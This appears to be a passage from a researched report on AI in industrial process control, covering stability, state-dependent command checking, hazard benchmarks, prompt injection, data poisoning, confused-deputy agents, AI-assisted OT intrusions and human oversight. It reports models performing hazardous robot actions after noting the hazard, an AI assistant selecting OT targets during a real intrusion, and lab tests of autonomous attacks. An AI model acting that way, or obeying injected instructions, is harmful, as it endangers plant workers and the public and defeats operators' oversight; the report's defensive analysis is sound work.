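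The model copied 75% of the equations correctly in a trial on 100 pages but only 36% over the whole document. About 65% of the pages were not diagrams, and the model extracted components from them that did not exist. It also missed connections that ran from one page to the next. Later steps did not recheck the result, so the errors carried over into every trace and explanation. The developers dropped this approach after it failed on the full document. They then consulted controls engineers and learned that the original software could export the logic directly. The version now in use at two gas power plants reads that export.

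### Delay

A correct decision can still arrive too late. Suppose a controller adjusts a tank's level at a rate of K times the error it measured τ minutes ago. In this simple case, the level settles only if

K × τ < π/2 ≈ 1.57

A controller that corrects at a rate of 20% of the error per minute can tolerate a delay of just under eight minutes, while one that corrects at 100% per minute can tolerate only about a minute and a half. With a longer delay, the controller keeps correcting in the same direction after the level has passed its target, and the swings grow.

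*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey, applies this kind of analysis to language models. It recommends using the model as a slow supervisor that adjusts targets while a fast conventional controller keeps the process stable. The model's response time then acts as a delay in adjusting the targets. If a call fails, the previous target stays in force, which may be harmless for an hour at night but not when the morning load arrives.

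They treat an invented answer as a disturbance and argue that the system can remain stable if the size of the error is limited. Under the earlier blower rule, a setpoint error of 0.3 changes the blower speed by 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 percentage points, which the process might absorb. If the model writes 20 instead of 2.0, the blower runs at full speed. The argument therefore applies only where something limits the error. Du and Chan call the lack of formal stability proofs for such systems the field's central open problem.

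In the acetone simulations, a language model's average decision took between 8 and 405 seconds, depending on the model and on how the software checked its proposals. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant during each decision, so these delays did not affect the results, but they could in a running plant. One pump failure shut the plant down after about seven minutes. Detecting that fault took two minutes in a separate test, so a 405-second decision would have come too late.

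Slower processes leave more time for each decision. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) proposes a schedule in which a language model gives aeration advice at most once every 30 minutes, even at a treatment plant with high-frequency AI support.

### Controllers that work against each other

Two controllers can each behave correctly and together cause trouble. Suppose two AI controllers run separate pumps on the same water main, and the pressure is 1 bar too low. Each makes a change that would correct the whole error on its own. Together they raise the pressure by 2 bar, so it is 1 bar too high. Both cut back, and the pressure returns to 1 bar too low.

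If each controller corrected 40% of the error, two of them would leave 20% of it after each step, and the pressure would soon settle. But with six controllers, the combined correction is 240%. An error of 1 bar becomes an error of 1.4 bar in the other direction, and each swing is larger than the last. A setting that was safe when engineers tested one controller can therefore become unsafe as a plant adds more. Learned controllers make this harder to predict, because a model trained before the other controllers were installed had no data on how they react.

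Conventional equipment has similar problems, and they can be hard to recognise. At the Korean plant, a drying unit's automatic control repeatedly stopped the unit although nothing had broken, so someone looking only for a broken part might not have found the cause. The operators also warn in their notes that a status flag can show normal operation during an abnormal cycle.

### When the same command is safe and unsafe

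A model with accurate readings, fast answers and a complete goal can still fail if it lacks the facts it needs to decide correctly. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026), a study from Singapore Management University, examines this problem in language models that judge commands to industrial controllers.

The study's main example is the command "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The machine has a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects someone reaching into the danger area. The machine may run if the curtain is clear and the other safety conditions hold, but if something interrupts the beams, an interlock requires a speed of zero. The same command is therefore safe in one machine state and unsafe in another. Other commands in the study also depend on the machine's state. For example, opening an inlet valve is safe when the tank is 50% full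 but not at 96%, and a heater may switch on at 40°C but not at 92°C.

It follows that no model can judge such commands from their text alone. The proof is short:

1. Take a command c that the rules allow in state s₁ and forbid in state s₂.
2. A model that receives only the text has the same input, c, in both cases.
3. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, it answers both cases alike, so one answer is wrong.
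4. If it answers at random and allows the command with probability q, it is right in s₁ with probability q and in s₂ with probability 1 − q. The expected number of correct answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2, whatever q is.

The proof holds however capable the model is, because neither a better model nor more safety training can recover a fact that is missing from the input. Adding the written rules doesn't help either, because a model given the rule "stop if the curtain is interrupted" still can't tell whether the curtain is interrupted now.

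To test this, the researchers wrote 15 pairs of cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair used the same command in two machine states, one where it should be allowed and one where it should be denied. In 12 pairs, the states differed in only one value. Four language models had to allow or deny each command, first seeing only its text, then the text and the rules, and finally the text, the rules and the machine state. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most common answer. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

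Without the machine state, none of the models could reliably tell the two cases apart. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B occasionally got one pair right, but their answers to identical questions varied, so these successes were luck. With the state, the results differed sharply. The table covers 50 cases, including the 30 paired ones.

| Model | Correct answers from text alone (of 50) | Correct answers with rules and state (of 50) | Correct pairs with rules and state (of 15) |
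|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33 | 48 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 18 | 43 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 28 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 34 | 0 |

Raw accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, would have been misleading here. From text alone, Mistral Small 24B denied every command and Mistral 7B allowed every command. They scored 66% and 34% because 33 of the 50 cases happened to require a denial. If 33 had required permission instead, the scores would have swapped. Neither model got a single pair right, and both scored 50% on balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight.

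The problem persists when the models are given the machine state they need to answer correctly. Llama 3.1 8B was right 34 times and Mistral 7B 28 times, but Llama denied 94% of the commands and solved no pairs, while Mistral solved four. A plant that chose between them on raw accuracy would pick Llama, even though it ignores the light curtain.

As a further check, the researchers swapped the two states in each pair. Mistral Small 24B gave the correct reversed answers in 14 of the 15 pairs and Qwen in 11, so both were responding to the values and not just to the presence of extra text. A simple program that applied the rules solved all 15 pairs. This confirms that the inputs contained enough information to determine the answers, but it isn't an independent test, because the same rules defined the correct answers.

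A model can judge some commands from text alone. If a machine's permitted range ends at 500 RPM, a request for 900 is wrong whatever state the machine is in. Mistral 7B denied 32 of 35 out-of-range commands when given the rules, compared with eight without them. Filters that screen text for harmful content are a poor substitute for the rules or for information about the machine's state. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands that depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers had labelled harmless.

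The proof is general, but the scores apply only to the models and cases tested. The four models are small, openly available and far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The researchers wrote the cases and most of the rules themselves, and 15 pairs are too few to estimate a failure rate. Nobody executed the commands on real or simulated equipment. The machine states were also complete, current and clearly labelled, which made the task easier than in a plant where a reading may be stale or missing. The situation is still realistic. Taukoor and colleagues cite an existing interface through which a language model changes values on a spray-coating machine, with no safety check between the model and the controller.

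### Tests of stronger models

Stronger models do better on related tasks, but not well enough to be dependable. In *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) tested ten models without tools on 200 questions about power systems. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, answered 73.5% correctly. On questions about whether a network would exceed its voltage, line or generator limits, it scored 62.5%, and the ten models averaged about 22%. An answer counted as wrong if it missed a violation, reported one that did not exist or named the wrong component. These questions often require a full calculation of the network's electrical state, so they are harder than comparing a reading with a rule.

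The models were also poor at recognising when they lacked information. Across all ten, 78% of answers were correct when the question contained enough facts, but only 41% were correct when it did not and the model should have said so. GPT-5.4 did much better than average, with 87.5% correct on the two kinds of question combined.

When Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 verified data on how the network was connected, its score on questions about connections rose from 70% to 97.5%. In a separate task, the model found the best places to connect small generators in 20% of cases by itself. With five rounds to test its proposals in a conventional power-flow program, it succeeded in 70% of cases but took a median of more than seven minutes. A rule of thumb with access to the same program found the best solution in 55% of cases almost instantly, but when it missed, its solutions were worse than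 the model's.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six newer models by giving them harmless-sounding instructions in a scene that contained a hazard. The facts needed to choose the safe response were always available. In one task, the instruction was to put anything that needed cooling in the fridge, but one item was a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge was for chemicals. The safe response was to decline and tell someone. If a model declined, a simulated operator pressed it up to three times to go ahead.

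The share of episodes that ended in the hazardous action rose from 14% when the models only described what a robot should do to 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. Three models with publicly available weights accounted for the increase, reaching 80% to 90% in the simulator. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31%. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting.

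The tasks took place in laboratories and kitchens, so the rates don't carry over to a chemical plant. But the results qualify the Singapore study. Supplying the machine state makes a correct decision possible, yet a model may identify the danger and carry out the command anyway. A plant that tests a model only in conversation could badly underestimate how often this will happen once the model has control. Alt also found that the safest models sometimes refused harmless tasks.

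### Public cases and the 2003 blackout

The failures described so far come from simulations, question sets, a research institute's test plant and an abandoned prototype. None is a commercial plant accident that investigators blamed on AI. Investigators of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal did not list AI among the causes either. This evidence confirms that the mechanisms exist, but we can't use it to estimate how many accidents AI has contributed to.

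Failures caused by AI would also be easy to miss, because an investigator who finds only a changed setpoint in the log may never learn that AI made the change. The general-purpose categories in incident databases may not capture what matters in telecommunications and energy, so *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes special categories for those sectors.

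The widely reported outages at US banks and on an internal network of the National Security Agency in November 2026 were IT failures, not failures of AI controlling a plant. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites statements to Congress that hurried security updates had triggered them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) likewise links some outages to patches for flaws that AI had uncovered. AI contributed indirectly, by finding flaws faster than organisations could safely fix them.

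The best-documented precedent, the blackout of 14 August 2003, did not involve AI. It cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. In its 2004 final report, the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran part of the grid. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working without alerting the operators, who did not find out for more than an hour.

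During that time, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had not kept trimmed, and each line disconnected. The operators received no alarms. Outside callers reported signs of trouble, but the control room's systems seemed to show normal conditions. The server that ran the alarm software failed, and so did its backup, which had taken over the stalled program. Computer staff restarted the system without checking with the operators that the alarms worked again. Soon after 16:05, another major line disconnected, and the failure spread across the region within minutes.

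A second tool failed that day because of bad data. The regional coordinator, MISO, used a program that estimates the state of the whole grid from measurements. The program had the wrong status for one line, so it could not produce a valid result. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on, and MISO lacked a reliable picture of the grid for most of the afternoon.

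An AI assistant that summarises alarms could fail in the same way. If it stops receiving data or leaves out an important alarm, the operator sees a short summary that looks just like one from a quiet shift.

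## How does AI change a plant's exposure to attack?

Installing AI in a plant gives attackers more ways to cause a wrong setpoint, because the AI comes with its own data, software, permissions and network connections. A wrong setpoint does the same damage whether a fault or an attacker caused it. AI also helps attackers who target the plant's ordinary controllers instead of its AI. Investigators have documented attackers using AI against a water company, but most of what agencies have published about attacks on a plant's own AI consists of warnings and hypothetical examples.

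### False data in training and in operation

Someone who can alter a model's training data can change what the model learns, which is known as data poisoning. Suppose an attacker edits the records used to train the ammonium forecast at the invented wastewater works, so that they understate the load on certain nights. The model then forecasts too little ammonium on similar nights, the optimiser supplies too little air, and the treated water breaches the permit. An auditor would find valid readings, an approved model version and a replay that matches the log. The problem looks like model drift, but retraining, the usual fix for drift, won't help while the false records remain in the data.

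The works can limit who may change the training data. It can also test each new version of the model on past records that it stores separately. If the new version forecasts 15% less ammonium than the old one for the same nights, an engineer should find out why before it goes into service.

Even a properly trained model will act wrongly on false live readings. A detector might fail to raise an alarm during a dangerous state, or an optimiser might cut the air supply as a heavy load arrives. The main defence is to separate the networks, because an attacker who can't reach the network that carries the readings can't change them there.

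Operators can also check the plant's readings against physical laws. Suppose the flow readings show that a tank with a surface area of 100 square metres is taking in 50 cubic metres an hour more than it releases. Its level should rise by half a metre an hour, so if the level reading stays flat, at least one of the readings is wrong. A short conventional program can make this check. It catches faults as well as attacks, so an engineer still has to find out which one caused the mismatch.

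### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so a supplier's email or a maintenance report can contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. The guidance on AI agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warns that such instructions can also reach an agent through web searches and the tools it uses. Prompt injection could cause a read-only assistant to leave an important alarm out of its summary, or an agent with write access to the control system to change a setpoint.

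The US National Security Agency (NSA), which helped publish the December 2025 principles on AI in OT, advises plants to push data out to a separate AI system where appropriate. A model given misleading input cannot reach the blower from behind an outbound gateway. The operator could still act on the model's false summary, so the original alarms need to stay visible on the HMI.

An outbound-only connection is enough for advisory AI, but closed-loop AI that runs outside the control network also needs a route for sending commands back in. The AI at the Veolia works evidently depends on such a route, because it loses control when its connection fails. For closed-loop control, a plant has to run the AI inside the control network or open a narrow inbound path. A firewall could limit that path to messages from one approved machine, and the receiving software could accept only one setpoint, within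 a fixed range.

### Why misuse of a trusted agent can look legitimate

An agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do. Under the principle of least privilege, a plant gives each person and program only the access that its task requires, but permissions tend to accumulate. Suppose a plant has an agent that looks up pump histories and books repairs. An engineer gives it permission to change setpoints for a test, and nobody revokes that permission afterwards. A contractor who is allowed to request repairs but not to operate the controls could now change a setpoint through the agent.

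Security specialists call an agent in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An intruder who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. In another hypothetical case, an agent meant only to install updates also deletes security logs when asked, because its permissions allow it and nothing checks who made the request.

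The logs look legitimate because every entry is true. The agent's account sent the command and had permission to send it, and the message arrived by its usual route, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar accounts or connections will not flag anything.

An auditor can recognise the misuse only if the log also identifies the original request and the person who made it. The plant should check every request against the permissions of both the requester and the agent. If an intruder steals the agent's credentials and sends commands directly, the log may contain no request. A setpoint change without a matching optimiser run should therefore trigger an alarm. This check is reliable only if the agent cannot alter the records.

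The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out any language-model agent that writes setpoints in a plant. It is unclear whether it would also rule out reinforcement-learning controllers such as those at Yokkaichi and Fadhili.

### Suppliers and new connections

A plant may buy its AI from one company, which uses a model from another and software components from many more. An attacker who compromises any of them could reach the plant through an ordinary update. Suppose one vendor's AI sets the oxygen targets at 200 wastewater plants. A tampered update could lower the targets at all of them on the same night, whereas an intruder in one control room affects only that plant.

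Attacks on ordinary controllers already suggest that a shared supplier can spread a weakness among its customers. After a wave of attacks on US water systems in July 2026, the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) noted that third parties had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may have let the attackers repeat a successful attack from one customer to the next.

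Compromised components are hard to find from inside the plant, so operators depend on what suppliers disclose. Besides a bill of materials, a contract can require the names of the companies that can change the model, a list of every outside connection the product makes, and prompt notice of any compromise. The operator can also install an update at one site and compare its behaviour with the previous version for a few weeks before installing it at the others.

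Disclosing connections matters because plants don't always know which ones they have. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that the July attacks most commonly involved PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem. CISA (2026) warned that even water organisations with mature security should check for such modems, because operators, vendors or integrators may have installed them without documenting it. Some AI products come with vendor links that a plant could also be unaware of, and an intruder could use them to change settings or disconnect equipment. To prevent this, a plant can route all remote access through a gateway that it controls and block any other remote connections.

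Some operators prefer to do without remote connections. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, quotes Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, who keeps remote-access technology out of his system because he thinks securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. That choice also rules out any AI that has to run in a vendor's data centre.

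Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their plants. Lee is chief executive of Dragos, which sells such monitoring, but CISA and the Coast Guard found poor logs at one infrastructure operator, which is consistent with this argument.

### Booz Allen's laboratory tests

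In October 2026, the US consulting firm and defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton published tests of AI models as attackers. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the firm ran eight scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory and that the models met every objective. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromise at the edge of the network to the industrial control network.

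The tests are good evidence that current models can do this kind of work, but they don't give a success rate against real plants. Booz Allen chose the eight scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of plants. Even if they were, eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%, at 95% confidence (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The 16 minutes start after the perimeter has failed, so the figure leaves out the time and luck an attacker needs to get that far.

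Tests in an isolated laboratory can't show how many working plants resemble it or how soon their staff would notice an intruder. Moving a piece of equipment is also not the same as causing an accident, because a real plant may have interlocks and a safety instrumented system (SIS) that stop the process before anyone gets hurt.

The speed should still concern defenders. If staff review security alerts once per eight-hour shift, an intrusion at a random time will go unreviewed for four hours on average. An attacker who needs 16 minutes would usually finish before the review, while a human attacker who needs several days would still be at work.

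Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 completed OT security assessments, and its *Build a Holistic OT Cybersecurity Strategy in 4 Steps* offers AI-driven threat detection for plants. For an earlier report, the company tested 18 US and Chinese models and concluded that a leading one could carry out a whole intrusion without human direction. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*, the company released that report alongside a new security product and said its countermeasures had cut the success of AI attackers by more than 95% in testing. This commercial interest is a reason to want other organisations to repeat the laboratory results, though it doesn't make those results wrong.

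### Warnings and incidents in 2026

The best-documented use of AI against a real plant's owner failed. In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the business network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, using commercial AI tools, mainly Anthropic's Claude, for much of the work. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) summarises Dragos's investigation. The AI identified a system connected to the water controls as a valuable target, although the attacker had not explicitly asked it to look for OT.

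The attempt to get into that system failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had compromised the controls. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* adds that the AI greatly sped up the use of published methods for attacking industrial systems but invented no new ones. The case is notable mainly because the attacker didn't need to know what a water utility's control equipment looks like.

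Dragos dismissed malware meant to sabotage water plants in Israel as "hype", saying it appeared to be ineffective and the work of amateurs using AI (CyberScoop, *Dragos*).

The US had been at war with Iran since February when, on 7 April, the EPA (2026), the federal environmental agency, joined the FBI, CISA and the NSA in warning that attackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting OT in the water sector and in some cases disrupting it. In late July, attackers disrupted water systems in several states. CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that attackers had targeted that month, in at least 12 states, though some of these may not have been disrupted.

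A pump stopped at the treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people. McLaughlin recounts that residents saved water and drew on a storage tank for the couple of hours it took workers to take manual control of the pump and restore the flow. Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told people to boil their water. The FBI received reports of pressure loss and flooding, and CISA reported that some utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period.

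At least one organisation noticed differences in the control logic across several sites and discovered that someone had modified its PLC project files. This shows why it is useful to compare the program in a controller with an approved copy, as an auditor would to find an undocumented change. CISA advises operators to keep a known clean backup of each controller's program in case an attacker locks them out.

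CISA's bulletin on these attacks does not mention AI. The attackers targeted equipment that was reachable from the internet and in some cases still had its factory password. By mid-August the US government had not officially named a culprit, although a cybersecurity expert told McLaughlin anonymously that intelligence linked the activity to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

In the next official warning, on 19 August, the NSA (2026) and four other US agencies announced that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to prepare for attacks on Siemens PLCs in the United States. The sectors at risk included energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing. The agencies said the possible effects included disrupted processes, safety incidents and damaged equipment, and told owners of other makes of PLC to protect theirs too. They recommended the familiar measures of installing patches, isolating controllers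 from the internet where possible, strictly controlling access and monitoring the network.

WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) stresses that the agencies regard this threat as active rather than theoretical. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* reports that the activity was mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, rather than confirmed destructive attacks. Both descriptions fit an attacker who is preparing but has not yet attacked, or has not yet succeeded.

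### AI for defence

The clearest measurement of a defensive benefit comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. Its ALOHA system uses AI to reconstruct attacks in a test environment, so that defenders can find gaps, fix them and try again. In a simulated water treatment plant at a facility that PNNL manages for CISA, researchers took three hours to prepare a defence against an attack of more than 100 steps. Reconstructing such an attack usually takes weeks, according to PNNL (2026). If that means two 40-hour working weeks, ALOHA was about 27 times as fast.

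The figure measures how quickly defenders can rehearse an attack, not how many attacks they then prevent. It also somewhat supports Booz Allen's finding about speed, because software that can rebuild a long attack in hours for a defender could presumably do the same for an attacker.

Detection is a more common use of AI. The Bristol project's detectors missed very little on a water testbed, but operators at a working plant also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose a detector checks the readings every minute and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal checks. With 525,600 minutes in a year, that is about 526 false alarms. If one real attack occurs that year and the detector catches it, the operators have to pick it out from 527 alarms. Grouping alarms that occur close together would reduce the number. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the number of false alarms per month at a comparable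 plant, as well as the share of attacks detected.

AI might also help plants inventory their equipment, for example by matching network traffic with drawings and purchase records. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) cites a government audit in which only 7 of 22 US civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices. The lists were due in September 2024. An AI-generated inventory needs checking against the equipment itself, because it will miss any device that sends no traffic and appears in no document.

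AI could also help protect rare equipment. A security company executive quoted in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said that a system may have only 12 copies in the world, too few to justify a dedicated security product, and that AI agents now make it affordable to build one. The argument is plausible, but it isn't backed by measurements, and the executive's company sells security services.

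Vanderbilt University and its partners are training AI agents to defend water systems in real time, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. To be useful, such an agent must be able to act on the plant, for instance by disconnecting a controller that seems compromised. If the agent is mistaken, or an attacker misleads it, its response could interrupt the water supply. Plants may want to let the agent isolate an office computer on its own but require an operator's approval before it disconnects a pump.

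In August, more than 100 technology, security and financial companies called for giving infrastructure operators wider access to defensive AI. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) reports its own experts' view that the difficulty is turning these tools into working defences, which takes trained staff and sound basic security. A small town with one or two water operators may have neither.

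The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to the US government on basic security, AI-enabled defence and resilience. They include protection for old equipment that nobody can patch and more money for poorly funded operators, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The report also emphasises manual operation, which few organisations say they could fully sustain for more than two days.

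The coalition is an industry group whose founding members, including Claroty, Nozomi Networks and Tenable, sell OT security products and stand to gain if Congress funds or requires more protection. The roundtables collected informed opinions but did not measure how much of the risk comes from AI.

### AI or old weaknesses?

According to the published evidence, most of the confirmed disruption so far stems from old weaknesses. The July attacks reached controllers that should never have been open to the internet. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, draws a similar lesson from Dragos's review of 2025, in which the most consequential attackers relied on long-standing flaws in plants' network layouts rather than new malware. Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief who now works for a security vendor, told Alspach that much of what happens in OT "does not require anything particularly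 novel." He expects AI mainly to increase the volume and pace of ordinary attacks.

Investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI, so the attackers in July may have used it even though the accounts don't mention it. But they would not have needed AI to find a controller with a factory password.

*OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the largest one-year jump in reported incidents that the SANS survey has recorded, and *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that detection has become slower. AI could have contributed to the rise in incidents, but so could the war with Iran, more connected equipment or a greater willingness to report.

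AI and exposed equipment multiply each other's effects, so assigning each a share of the blame is also misleading. Suppose attackers probe 200 plants a month, 10% of plants have a controller open to the internet, and half of the attempts on those plants succeed. That gives 10 incidents a month. The table shows how that number changes if AI lets attackers probe three times as many plants, and if the share of plants with an exposed controller falls from 10% to 1%.

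| Plants probed per month | Incidents if 10% of plants are exposed | Incidents if 1% are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 200, without AI | 10 | 1 |
| 600, with AI | 30 | 3 |

Of the 30 incidents in the worst case, 20 would not have happened without AI, and 27 would not have happened with less exposure. These numbers add up to more than 30 because most of the incidents needed both AI and the higher exposure. Plant owners can't influence how many attackers use AI, but they can disconnect controllers. In this example, doing so reduces the incidents to 3, compared with 10 if the controllers stayed connected and attackers had no AI.

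The calculation covers only attacks that arrive directly from the internet. In Mexico, the intruder started in the business network, and Booz Allen's models also had to move inward. Separating the business and control networks, with enough monitoring to notice an intruder within minutes, can block that route, but taking controllers off the internet does not. Both measures are older than language models, but gaps in them are now riskier for a plant that could once rely on attackers being slow or inexperienced.

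AI has probably permanently weakened the protection that plants traditionally got from obscurity. Many plants run unusual equipment that few outsiders used to understand, and most attackers didn't think it was worth the effort to learn about it. Several experts told Alspach that AI now supplies much of that knowledge quickly and with little effort. A patch can't restore a plant's obscurity, and many owners will face better-informed attackers long before they replace their controllers.

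## Can human operators meaningfully oversee AI control?

Plants often count on an operator to notice and stop a wrong setpoint written by an AI, whether a fault or an attacker caused it. Operators can do this when the AI's decisions are few and slow enough to check. If the AI adjusts equipment every few seconds, an operator who has to approve each change has little time to check it. People can instead decide in advance what the AI may do, or watch the process and take over when something looks wrong, though automation tends to erode the skills they need to take over.

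### Four tests

Operators can meaningfully oversee AI control if they have the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. If an operator had to approve the 03:10 setpoint change from the invented example, they would need to see the forecast of 40 kg per hour and the relaxed ammonium limit, not just the new target of 1.7. They would also need a few free minutes, enough experience to know whether 40 kg per hour is low for that kind of night, and permission to reject the change without calling a manager first.

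Doing well on one test doesn't make up for failing another. An expert who has only two seconds to review a bad command can't prevent it, and neither can a trainee who has plenty of time but doesn't know what normal overnight operation looks like.

How hard the tests are to pass depends on the operator's role:

| Test | Approving each action | Supervising, with the power to intervene | Setting limits in advance |
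|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The reasons for each request and the current state of the plant | Signs of trouble among mostly normal readings | The conditions in which the limits will apply |
| Time | Seconds or minutes per request | From the first visible sign until the damage | Days or weeks |
| Skill | Judging a proposal | Diagnosing a fault and running the process without the AI | Knowing how the process behaves at its extremes |
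| Authority | Rejecting the request | Switching the AI off | Refusing or withdrawing closed-loop operation |

Industrial operators already oversee AI in three ways. At California's grid operator, AI agents check outage requests and human reviewers then decide on them. Staff at Yokkaichi watched the AI move two valves and could stop it at any time. Veolia's managers give the aeration AI a standing authorisation, which they can withdraw.

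The usual problem with human approval is that reviewers have too little time. At the California operator, 40 hours of analyst time for about 700 outage requests is roughly 3.4 minutes per request. If AI cut the total to four hours, reviewers would have about 20 seconds for each. They could still spend 3.4 minutes on each request they read if they read only those the AI flagged, but then nobody would check the ones it missed.

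Supervision demands more information and skill, because the operator has to spot the problem unprompted and then solve it. An engineer setting limits has plenty of time, but has to foresee conditions that may not have occurred yet.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why supervision is so difficult. Her paper "Ironies of Automation" dealt with process plants and aircraft long before they used modern AI, but its argument carries over:

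1. Designers automate a process partly because they consider operators unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks that they could not work out how to automate.
2. What remains is mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
3. People are bad at watching something that rarely changes. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep this up for much more than half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail, which took FirstEnergy's operators more than an hour in the 2003 blackout.
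4. Taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators acquire both by running the plant, which the automation now does for them.
5. The automation handles the routine cases, so the operator has to step in during the unusual ones, which need more skill than average.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, in which operators seldom need to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. She also noted that the first operators of an automated plant have usually run it by hand, experience their successors lack. Retirements at plants such as Yokkaichi make this lack of experience a practical problem.

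Another argument in the paper applies even more directly to AI. If a company installs a computer because it makes a decision better or faster than a person, the person can't check that decision in real time by making it again, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An operator can tell that an oxygen setpoint of 0.2 is absurd, but may not know whether 1.7 is better than 1.8.

The severity of the problem depends on how often the automation needs help. If it never does, lost skill hardly matters, and if it needs help every day, operators stay in practice. The worst case is in between, such as a controller that works for 11 months and then fails during a storm. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in highly automated plants, where an operator who has had little to do becomes critical when an alarm sounds.

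### How often people accept bad advice

Advisory AI keeps the operator involved, but it can weaken their judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey's much-cited 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes both automation bias and complacency to how people divide their attention. An operator watching several screens will pay the least attention to one that has always been right.

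Recent experiments suggest that people accept bad AI advice in a minority of cases. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, received advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9% of trials (143 cases among 1,592 people), and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice, which in a plant could mean ignoring an accurate warning. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that the AI fails to mention, which may be the greater danger in a control room.

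Experts can also be misled by AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they revised their estimate to the AI's side of a threshold. The revision corrected a mistake in 29 assessments and introduced one in 38, about 7% of the total. Because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right, the experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it appeared to make them larger.

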